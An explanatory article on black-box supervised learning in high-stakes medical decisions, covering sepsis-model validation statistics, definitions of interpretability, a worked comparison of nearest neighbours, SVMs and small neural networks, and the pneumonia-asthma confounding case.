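# Black-box supervised learning in high-stakes decisions and the problem of unexplained failures

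## What are black-box models, and what is a high-stakes decision?

In supervised learning, a program fits a function to examples whose correct outputs people already know, then uses it to predict outputs for new cases. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients will deteriorate, courts to estimate which defendants will be arrested again, and lenders to estimate who will repay. A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Several well-known methods of supervised learning, including support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours and neural networks, usually return a prediction without any reason that a doctor, judge or engineer could check. The missing reason hardly matters when a model recommends films, but it matters in a high-stakes decision, where a single error can deprive someone of life, health or liberty. Without a reason to check, nobody can readily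 tell what caused a wrong prediction or whether the same error will affect the next patient.

### A sepsis alarm, from features to false alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Giving fluids and antibiotics early lowers the death rate, so hospitals want early warning. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic medical records, offers a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025, as reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

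The inputs to a model are its features, and the label is the recorded outcome it is trained to predict. The second version of Epic's sepsis model has 66 features, chosen from 900 candidate variables. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model at three hospitals around Boston, using the same definition of sepsis that Epic had used in development. A patient counted as septic once staff had ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and a score of organ dysfunction had risen by at least two points. Because the definition depends on what doctors order, a patient whose infection nobody suspected is labelled "no sepsis" in the data used to train the model.

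Write $x$ for a patient's features, $y$ for the label (1 for sepsis, 0 for none) and $f$ for the function. Training searches among functions of some chosen type for one that keeps the average error over $n$ past patients small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss $L$ penalises the gap between prediction and label. The sum has no term for causes or reasons. A flexible enough function can bring it close to zero by memorising the patients it has seen, so developers keep some patients out of training. Li, Lv and Wang (2026), in *Early Prediction of Cardiac Arrest Based on Time-Series Vital Signs*, trained a neural network on six vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation. They divided 4,063 patients at random into a training set of 2,844, a validation set of 406 for choosing the model's settings, and a test set of 813 that was not used in training. Error on the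 test set estimates error on future patients, as long as the future patients resemble the tested ones.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses "internal validation" for testing a model on the population that supplied its training data and "external validation" for testing it on people from another place, period or setting.

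Tuttle and colleagues carried out an external validation, with the model running silently so that no alert reached the staff. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalisations, or 3.3%. With the alert threshold at 25 points, the hospitalisations divide as follows (the right-hand column follows from the reported rates):

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | about 3,830 |
| No alert | 399 | about 27,070 |

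Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 87.6%. Because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by nearly thirty to one, even the remaining 12.4% amount to almost 4,000 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was only 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

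Accuracy is misleading here. The model classified about 87% of hospitalisations correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 96.7% while missing every case.

Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86. But because the AUC depends only on the ranking, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the probabilities from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even the risk of a woman at extremely high risk would then appear too low to justify major surgery. They conclude that no AUC value, however high, makes a model useful.

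"False alarm rate" can mean two different quantities. Li and colleagues define it as the share of alarms that are false, but the 6.7% they report is 1 minus their specificity of 93.3%, which is the share of uneventful cases that set off an alarm. These numbers are very different when the outcome is rare. If one case in a hundred were a cardiac arrest, a model with their sensitivity (85.9%) and specificity would raise an alarm in only 6.7% of uneventful cases, but nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

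### What makes a model a black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The first version of Epic's model, from 2018, fits only the second definition. It was a penalised logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the features and uses a formula to turn it into a probability. Anyone with the weights could recompute a score with a calculator, so any opacity it had for a doctor came from Epic keeping the weights private. The second version is also proprietary, but it adds up the outputs of a series of decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, and would still not be easy to follow if Epic published it in full.

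Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since seeing the code doesn't help someone who cannot read it. The third and deepest is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and human reasoning, which leaves even specialists unable to restate what the model has learned. Burrell illustrates this with a spam filter and a program that recognises handwritten digits. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of skill, but neither does much about the mismatch. A fault in a secret scoring tool is therefore poor evidence against neural networks as such. Publishing a neural network's code, in turn, does little for people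 who want to know how it reached a result.

The opposite of a black box is a transparent model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent.

- **The whole model.** A person could take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Its parts.** Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree collects all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
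- **The training algorithm.** People understand how the learning procedure behaves. For linear models there is a proof that training arrives at a unique solution; for deep neural networks Lipton found no comparable guarantee.

A model can be transparent at one level and opaque at another, and its type alone doesn't determine how transparent it is. Lipton argues that a linear model with many features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even the parts of a model that are easy to read can mislead. For example, the weight that connects vaccination with the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

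*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls a learned model "glass-box" if experts can inspect its logic and "black-box" if it resists inspection even by experts. The paper accepts that the border between the two is a matter of degree, and that a regression with thousands of variables can also be too complex for people to understand. One of its glass-box examples is a logistic regression that scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can read its coefficients. Few decisions carry higher stakes than those of a child-protection office, so high stakes do not by themselves require an opaque model.

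Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it. For instance, they might allow only a handful of features or require the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain feature rises. A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a finished model's output that a separate procedure produces. Rudin opposes relying on such explanations when the stakes are high.

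### Three questions inside "why?"

Suppose the sepsis alarm goes off and the physician on duty asks why. She may want to know how the model computed the score, including which features and what arithmetic took it past 25. She may want to know why patients develop sepsis, which involves bacteria, blood vessels and the immune system. Or she may want to know whether the alert is a good enough reason to start antibiotics.

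A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. Epic's first model included antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list as a possible reason for its poor performance. Presumably an antibiotic raised the score, since doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect infection. "The score is high because of the antibiotics" would then accurately describe the computation, but it would be absurd as an explanation of the disease. It would also hardly justify treatment, because the alert would only reflect a suspicion that a doctor had already acted on.

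Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that research on explainable AI regularly confuses these questions. They call the actual reasons for a decision its explanation and good reasons for it a justification, and note that the two often differ. Tim Miller makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made.

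In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's structure and "explainability" to mean connecting that structure with existing knowledge of the subject. A model can be interpretable without being explainable. For example, a researcher can inspect what a layer of an image-recognising network responds to and still find no physical quantity that corresponds to it. These definitions are far from standard. Miller treats the two words as equivalents, so a claim that a model is "explainable" means little until one knows which question the explanation answers.

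Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate the case for using a model, which concerns everyone it will be used to judge, from the information one person needs to demand that a decision be revoked. Developers and institutions have the burden of proving that the model is reliable, while a person who contests a decision has to find the error in it. European data protection law already provides for such challenges, since Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires safeguards that include the right "to contest the decision". Huang and Grote note that some philosophers reject the split and hold that no algorithmic decision is justified without reasons for that particular decision.

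Much of what follows depends on distinguishing questions of computation, cause and justification, because a remedy that addresses one is easily mistaken for an answer to the others.

### When one error is enough

The stakes depend on the decision, so the same model can be used for both high-stakes and low-stakes decisions. A sepsis score has low stakes when it helps a manager plan next month's staffing, but high stakes at the bedside, where it can determine whether a patient gets antibiotics in time. Rudin's examples of high stakes include medical care, bail, parole, and a pollution model that rated heavily polluted air as safe to breathe.

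In such settings the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps clinicians choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. A common recommendation is to choose the advanced operation when the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a woman with an estimated risk of 20% would get the advanced operation from some of them and the conservative one from others. They disagree about how to value the outcomes, and a more accurate model would not resolve that.

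As Huang and Grote set it out, the standard case for trusting a model is inductive. If the test set is large and future cases come from the same distribution, the error rate in the test predicts the error rate in use, however the model works. This is a serious argument that opacity does not matter for reliability. It is sound over many cases, but a doctor treating one patient needs the error rate for patients like that one.

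Those rates can differ a great deal. In the Boston data, the sepsis model caught 62% of cases overall, but 67.1% among patients over 69 and only 35.2% among those under 34. It also raised false alarms for about a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

Whether accuracy is measured per hospitalisation or per prediction matters as much as which group is measured. The AUC of 0.86 comes from one score per hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which requires knowing when onset occurred. Nurses and doctors see predictions one at a time, without that knowledge. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues, who studied versions tuned to each of four health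 systems, found a much smaller drop, from 0.82–0.92 per hospital stay to 0.75–0.86 per prediction over a four-hour horizon. The size of the drop evidently depends on the hospital and the method, but in both studies individual predictions were less reliable than the AUC per hospital stay suggested.

Averaging over different outcomes can similarly make a model look better than it is. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* reports an AUC of 0.96 for an approved intensive-care model at an independent Korean hospital. Of the 2,782 arrests there, 2,129 were deaths without any attempt at resuscitation. The AUC was 0.87 for the arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, which are arguably the ones where a warning could help most.

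Dividing the data more finely, by age, sex, ward and hour of stay, doesn't solve the problem, because the groups soon become too small. The sensitivity of 35.2% for patients under 34 already rests on 19 detections among 54 cases, and there is no track record at all for a group that consists of one particular patient. It also matters which cases a model gets wrong, so two models with the same error rate can differ in whether they need a human supervisor. Lipton observes that nothing is lost by handing decisions to a model that errs only where people also err, but if it fails on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a human supervisor.

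## How do SVMs, nearest neighbours and neural networks reach an output?

Six invented patients show how the three methods work and where their predictions differ. Each patient has two blood test results, $x$ and $y$, and a known outcome. A (1, 1), B (2, 1) and C (1, 2) survived, while D (4, 4), E (5, 4) and F (4, 5) died. A new patient, P, has results of 3.4 and 2. Survival counts as −1 and death as +1, so a positive score predicts death. The two groups are far apart, so any sensible method can separate them, but P lies in the gap between them.

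### Nearest neighbours: a vote among past patients

The k-nearest neighbours method involves almost no training. The program stores the past patients, finds the $k$ who are most similar to the new one, and takes a majority vote. "Similar" usually means close in straight-line distance. Write $p$ for the new patient's pair of results, $p_i$ for those of stored patient $i$, and $t_i$ for that patient's outcome (+1 or −1). The prediction is the sign of

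$$f(p)=\sum_i t_i\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\lVert p-p_i\rVert \le d_k(p)\}$$

where $d_k(p)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest patient and the bold 1 equals one for patients within that distance and zero for everyone else. These are the distances from P, before and after a change of units:

| Patient | Outcome | Distance from P | Distance with $y$ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | survived | 2.60 | 2.45 |
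| B | survived | 1.72 | 1.49 |
| C | survived | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| D | died | 2.09 | 1.17 |
| E | died | 2.56 | 1.89 |
| F | died | 3.06 | 1.62 |

With $k=3$ the neighbours are B, D and C, who vote two to one for survival. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting the second test in a unit twice as large, so that every value of $y$ halves. The patients' blood is the same, but the nearest neighbours are now D, B and F, who vote two to one for death. The distance formula adds differences in $x$ and $y$ as if they were the same kind of quantity, so the choice of units determines how much each test counts. The list of neighbours doesn't show this choice, so it is easy to overlook.

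The list of neighbours is still useful. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) argues that the neighbours are evidence for a prediction, and that looking at the neighbours of wrongly classified cases often suggests a better distance or set of features. A doctor who saw that the prediction of survival for P depended on B and C could pull both records and judge whether those patients really resembled P. She could also see how weak the evidence was, because without B in the data the three nearest patients would be D, C and E, and the prediction would be death.

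She could not see which blood test mattered. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) describes this as a gap in a method generally considered interpretable, and proposes a measure to fill it. For each feature, the measure is the average distance from the new case to its nearest cases of the other class, minus the average distance to its nearest cases of the predicted class. For P, using three patients from each class, this gives −1.13 for the first test and +1.67 for the second. So P resembles the dead on the first test and the survivors on the second, which also explains why shrinking the second test reverses the vote. These numbers are a useful summary, but the program never computes them when it votes, and they would change with the number of patients averaged.

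*Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that points become hard to tell apart by distance as the number of dimensions, or features, grows. If patients are described by $d$ independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, two random patients differ on $d/2$ features on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}/2$. With 16 features that is 8 give or take 2, so some patients are clearly closer than others. With 10,000 features it is 5,000 give or take 50, so the nearest patient is hardly nearer than one picked at random. Real measurements are correlated, which makes the effect milder, but a long list of features can still leave a doctor looking at neighbours who are not much like her patient.

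### Support vector machines: a weight per feature, or a weight per patient

A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest empty strip between the two classes. Among the survivors, B and C are closest to the deaths, and both lie on the line $x+y=3$. Among the deaths, D is closest to the survivors, on the line $x+y=8$. The boundary runs halfway between, at $x+y=5.5$. By convention the score is −1 on one edge of the strip and +1 on the other, which fixes it completely:

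$$f(x,y)=0.4x+0.4y-2.2$$

For P this gives $1.36+0.8-2.2=-0.04$, which is only just on the "survive" side. The method finds the weight vector $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ while keeping $t_i(w\cdot p_i+b)\ge 1$ for every patient. The strip's width is $2/\lVert w\rVert$, here about 3.54, so smaller weights give a wider strip. If the classes overlap, the method allows some patients inside the strip or on the wrong side of it, but adds a penalty for doing so.

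The score of −0.04 is not a probability. *Support Vector Machines*, the SVM guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that the library has to fit a separate model to the scores to obtain probabilities. These can conflict with the scores, so the program may class a case as positive while estimating the probability that it is positive at less than 0.5.

The weights, however, are easy to interpret. One extra unit on either test adds 0.4 to every patient's score, whatever the result of the other test. P would cross the boundary if either result rose by slightly more than 0.1.

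Like the vote, this boundary depends on units. The guide strongly recommends rescaling the features before training, because SVMs are not scale invariant. If the laboratory halves $y$ and the hospital retrains the model, the score in terms of the original results becomes $0.64x+0.24y-2.52$. P's score is now +0.14, so the model predicts death. A doctor could read the new weights as easily as the old ones, but could not tell from them that a change of units had reversed the prediction.

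The same linear model has another form, in terms of patients. As *Support Feature Machines* (2019) sets out, the weight vector is itself a combination of training cases. Only the patients on the edges of the strip contribute to it, and they are called support vectors. Here they are B, C and D, with weights of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.16:

$$f(p)=0.16\,(D\cdot p)-0.08\,(B\cdot p)-0.08\,(C\cdot p)-2.2$$

The dot product $D\cdot p$ multiplies the two patients' results test by test and adds the products, so for P it is $4\times3.4+4\times2=21.6$. The three terms come to $3.456-0.704-0.592=2.16$, and subtracting 2.2 gives −0.04 again. *Behavioral analysis of support vector machine classifier with Gaussian kernel* (2020) points out that removing a support vector moves the boundary, but removing any other patient does not. The hospital could therefore delete A, E and F without changing any prediction. If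 it deleted B and retrained, P's score would rise to +0.11, so here too the prediction of survival depends on one record.

Many classes cannot be separated by a straight line. To get a curved boundary, an SVM replaces the dot product with a kernel, a function that measures similarity in some other way. The most popular choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$K(p,p_i)=e^{-\gamma\lVert p-p_i\rVert^2}$$

which equals 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The setting $\gamma$ controls how fast it falls. With $\gamma=0.5$, retraining on the six patients turns all of them into support vectors. A gets a weight of 0.24, D gets 0.25, the other four get 0.62 each, and the constant is practically zero. P scores −0.13. B alone contributes −0.14, and the other five terms almost cancel out.

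In the linear version, multiplying out the sum over patients recovers the weights, 0.4 and 0.4. This is impossible with the Gaussian kernel, because each exponential contains both tests and the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The score rises at a rate of 0.36 per unit of $x$ and 0.27 per unit of $y$, but only near P. A patient with results of (8, 4), far worse on the first test than anyone who died, scores 2.6 under the linear model. The Gaussian model gives this patient about 0.01, compared with 1 for patient E at (5, 4), because (8, 4) is far from every patient in the data and every term is therefore close to zero. A doctor who had concluded from the rates near P that higher results mean higher risk would be wrong about this patient's Gaussian score.

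When a scikit-learn user asked on the library's mailing list how to get feature weights from an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, Mueller (2020) replied, in *ask a question about weights for features in svc with rbf kernel*, that kernel SVMs have no such coefficients. The library does supply the support vectors and their weights, which make up the whole model, so the lack of feature weights is not due to secrecy or poor documentation.

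*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) groups Gaussian SVMs with nearest neighbours as case-based reasoning. Both methods compare a new patient with stored ones. Nearest neighbours gives the $k$ closest patients one vote each and ignores the rest, while the Gaussian SVM gives a vote to every support vector (a training case it keeps), weighted by a bell curve that falls with distance. The width of that curve matters as much as $k$ does. If it is too narrow, the model responds only to near-copies of its training cases, and if it is too wide, the model treats all cases as nearly alike.

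Even a linear SVM becomes hard to grasp when it has enough features. In her paper distinguishing three sources of opacity, Jenna Burrell examined a linear SVM that filters spam. Its features are 1,899 words with one weight each, so anyone can look up how much "Nigeria" counts towards classifying an email as spam. When Burrell removed some words from an email, its classification flipped for a simple reason: without those words' weights, the total crossed the threshold. But people recognise a scam from its story, such as a stranger offering a share of a fortune, and no weight in the filter corresponds to a story. The filter's parts are transparent in Lipton's sense, but a person can't take in the filter as a whole.

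### Neural networks: weights that depend on other weights

A neural network computes intermediate quantities from the features and then combines them. In the simplest kind, each intermediate quantity, or hidden unit, takes a weighted sum of the features and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

$$f(p)=\sum_j c_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot p+b_j)+c_0$$

Here are two networks with two hidden units each:

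$$f_1=\max(0,\,x+y-5)-\max(0,\,x-y-1)-1$$
$$f_2=2\max(0,\,x-2.5)+\max(0,\,y-4.5)-1$$

Both networks score A, B and C at −1. For D, E and F, the first network gives 2, 3 and 3, and the second gives 2, 4 and 2.5. Both therefore classify all six patients correctly. For P, the first gives $0.4-0.4-1=-1$ and predicts survival, while the second gives $1.8+0-1=0.8$ and predicts death.

Nothing in the training data favours either network. SVMs use the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-t\,f(p))$, which is zero whenever a score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Under this loss, both networks have a total error of zero. If P dies, the second network will have been right, but the hospital could not have learned this in advance from any calculation on the six patients.

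The networks also depend on different blood tests near P. Both hidden units of the first network are active there, so its formula simplifies to $(x+y-5)-(x-y-1)-1=2y-5$ and the first test cancels out. In the second network only the first hidden unit is active, so the formula is $2x-6$ and the second test has no effect. Two doctors using these networks would rely on different tests for the same patient, and the training results would not show it.

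Including the versions with rescaled data, seven models have now classified the six patients without a mistake:

| Model | Prediction for P | Change in score per unit of $x$, near P | Change per unit of $y$, near P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | survive, 2 to 1 | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours, $y$ halved | die, 2 to 1 | – | – |
| Linear SVM | survive (−0.04) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Linear SVM, $y$ halved | die (+0.14) | 0.64 | 0.24 |
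| Gaussian SVM | survive (−0.13) | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| First network | survive (−1) | 0 | 2 |
| Second network | die (+0.8) | 2 | 0 |

Six patients is a very small sample, and more data near P would rule out some of these models. But large models with equal test accuracy can also disagree about individual cases.

The network a developer ends up with depends partly on chance. Training usually starts from random weights. The algorithm uses a small batch of cases to estimate how changing each weight would affect the error, moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. An SVM's training problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Rudin and Carlson contrast this with neural networks, where the error surface is highly non-convex and the result can vary with the starting weights, step size and optimisation method.

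Burrell found that the weights of a small network for recognising handwritten digits differed between two runs. Different weights do not necessarily produce different behaviour, because swapping the two hidden units of $f_1$ would change the list of weights but none of the predictions, and a network with many hidden units has an enormous number of such rearrangements. A particular weight therefore has no fixed meaning across runs, and an auditor who worked out what the seventh hidden unit did in one run could not expect the seventh unit to do the same in the next.

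A person could work through $f_1$ and $f_2$ by hand. In *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, Burkart and Huber (2020) give neural networks with one hidden layer as their example of a class of black-box models, but $f_1$ and $f_2$ are easier to follow than the spam filter, as Lipton's remark about compact networks would suggest.

Modern networks can have millions of weights. At one multiplication per second, a person working nonstop would need more than eleven days to get through a million of them for one patient. A computer can do the arithmetic and print every step, but the bigger problem is that the steps can't be reduced to a short set of rules. Each hidden unit is either active or not, and each pattern of active units has its own linear formula, as with $2y-5$ and $2x-6$ above, so a formula that is correct for one patient may not apply to the next. Two units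 allow at most four patterns. A hundred units allow up to $2^{100}$, and although geometry rules out many of them when there are few features, too many remain to write out as a table of rules.

Each additional layer in a neural network takes the weights further from anything a doctor has measured. A weight in the first layer multiplies a blood test result, but by the fifth layer a weight multiplies a combination of combinations of those results. Burkart and Huber describe the parameters of deep models as often abstract and disconnected from the real world. Such a weight may be essential to the prediction without corresponding to any named medical concept.

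### Which features decided the case?

People affected by a decision often want a short account of which facts about them settled it. One exact version of this is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. The full set of features is always sufficient but uninformative, so the useful answer is the smallest sufficient set.

For nearest neighbours, neither of P's test results is sufficient alone to determine the prediction. If $x$ stays at 3.4 and $y$ rises to 10, the nearest patients are the three who died, and the same happens if $y$ stays at 2 and $x$ rises to 10. The linear SVM also needs both results. In the first network, however, $y=2$ is sufficient, because the two hidden units cancel each other and the score stays at −1 whatever the value of $x$. In the second network, $x=3.4$ is sufficient for a prediction of death.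 Surprisingly, the networks' predictions for P have shorter explanations of this kind than those of nearest neighbours and the linear SVM, which have a better reputation for clarity.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common view that nearest neighbours explains itself. It argues that showing the neighbours can be impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features and it is not clear which ones matter. A doctor comparing two patients' records, with 800 entries each, may still not understand the output. The paper considers explanations in terms of features instead, and proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output, is NP-hard for every odd $k$, including $k=1$. Anyone can check every possible set when there are only two tests, but not when there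 are hundreds. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve NP-hard problems quickly as the number of features grows, and none exists unless P = NP.

The difficulty of the other questions depends on how the model measures distance. With straight-line distance, a program can find the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction in a reasonable time, provided $k$ is small and fixed. It can also find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, by removing features one at a time and checking that the rest still guarantee the prediction. This may not be the smallest sufficient reason, since removing features in a different order might give a smaller one. When the features are yes/no values and distance is the number of features that differ, even finding the smallest change is NP-hard.

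An earlier paper, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), proposes calling one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions are computationally easier to answer. For linear models with yes/no features, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. Each feature changes the score by a fixed amount, so a program can rank the features by how far changing them could move the score towards the opposite result, then keep the highest-ranked ones until the rest can no longer reverse the result. For neural networks of the kind above, the problem is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which most theorists believe is harder than NP. The later paper proves the same for nearest neighbours with $k\ge3$ and yes/no features, so by this measure the method is as hard to explain as a neural network,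 despite its reputation for being interpretable.

That result concerns only the worst case, and the 2020 paper explicitly does not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. The ranking also depends on the question. When a few features are fixed, counting how many combinations of the others would lead to a positive prediction is as hard for linear models as for neural networks, although linear models are the standard example of clarity.

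Hard problems are sometimes manageable in practice, too. The 2026 paper tested solvers, programs that search efficiently through huge numbers of possibilities, on random data and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one example, a model with $k=1$ classified an image as a 4, and changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels made the model classify it as a 9. The changed pixels correspond to the strokes that distinguish the two digits, so the explanation makes sense to a person, whereas a list of 784 values would not. With hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases, solvers found explanations in less than two minutes on a laptop. However, all of these tests used a single neighbour, and they covered smallest changes and irreducible sufficient reasons but not the smallest sufficient reason. Whether solvers can find the smallest sufficient reason on hospital data remains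 open.

### What a person can read off each model

A linear SVM with a few features is the easiest of these methods to explain. Its weights apply to every patient, and a doctor can work out by hand what would have changed the result. Nearest neighbours is the next easiest. It provides real cases, which a doctor may find more persuasive than a weight, but she has to guess which features made them similar, and the method becomes less useful as the records get longer. A Gaussian SVM has the same weakness, and its answer may also depend on hundreds of support vectors with unequal weights instead of three neighbours with one vote each. A large neural network is the hardest to explain because it provides neither a stable weight for each feature nor a list of comparable patients.

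The order holds only for models of realistic size, and a model of one type can sometimes be rewritten as another. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) shows how to rewrite a nearest-neighbour classifier as a three-layer neural network with exactly the same decision boundary. The network's first layer compares pairs of neighbours from opposite classes. In this case the network is more informative than the original form, because it can be used to calculate how much each feature contributed.

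Calling all three methods "black boxes" is most misleading after something has gone wrong. If the linear SVM misjudges P, an investigator can see that the score was −0.04, that a rise of little more than 0.1 in either test would have reversed its sign, and that the whole prediction depended on patient B. The calculation is easy to follow, so the error must have another cause, such as the units, a missing blood test or having only six patients. Replacing the SVM with another readable model would fix none of these. A large network can have the same faults, but an investigator cannot find them by reading its weights.

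## Why can a model predict an outcome without knowing its cause?

A feature helps a model predict an outcome if the two vary together, even if the feature has no influence on the outcome. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but the storm causes the fall, and moving the needle back up would not affect the weather. Someone who only wants to know whether to expect rain can ignore this distinction, but it matters when people use a prediction to choose an action that changes the outcome, as doctors do when they decide where to treat a patient.

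### The pneumonia study

Pneumonia patients at low risk of dying can often recover at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay. In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh set out to identify these patients by computer. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight models trained on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested on another 4,352. The records came from 78 US hospitals and contained 46 features per patient, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma. The label was whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did.

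The eight models included logistic regression, nearest neighbours with $k=400$, a neural network with eight hidden units, and a set of if-then rules. The researchers measured the share of patients predicted to survive who had died. When each model predicted survival for about 30% of patients, this error rate was below 1.5% for all eight. No two models' error rates differed by more than one percentage point anywhere in the range tested.

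*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports a much bigger lead for the neural network on one of the project's data sets, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients described above, the lead was only about 0.02. The larger gap apparently comes from a separate group of 2,287 patients. For this group, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives AUCs of 0.863 and 0.774 for predicting "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. This gap probably overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. A set of readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly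 worse than the network.

One rule learned during the project was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This surprised the team because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals admitted asthmatics immediately, often straight to intensive care, and asthmatics may also have sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, so the models associated asthma itself with the lower death rate. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgement, and neither of Caruana's accounts gives death rates with and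 without intensive care.

The project had planned a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate for it. The team was confident that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, although nobody could confirm this by reading its weights. Caruana and colleagues list several possible repairs, such as retraining without asthmatics or removing the asthma feature, so this problem alone would not have ruled the network out. The team rejected it because they could not tell what else might need repairing. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home.

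The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but as a single negative weight, which anyone could see and change to zero or a positive number. The worry about other patterns proved reasonable, because two decades later, readable additive models trained on the same patients also assigned lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains these patterns as well.

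### From a correct prediction to a fatal decision

An example with invented numbers shows how the harm would have happened. A hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, all treated as inpatients. The 100 with asthma went to intensive care, where 5% died. Of the other 900, 10% died. 30% of the asthmatics would have died at home, but none were treated there, so the records don't include this death rate.

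| | Patients | Deaths in hospital | Predicted risk | Risk at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5 | 5% | 30% |
| No asthma | 900 | 90 | 10% | not given |

A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. Both predictions are correct, and a test on new patients from the same hospital would confirm them. The hospital then decides to send home every patient with a predicted risk below 8%. Of the next 1,000 patients, the 100 asthmatics go home and 30 of them die, instead of 5. The other 900 stay in hospital and 90 die, as before, so total deaths rise from 95 to 120.

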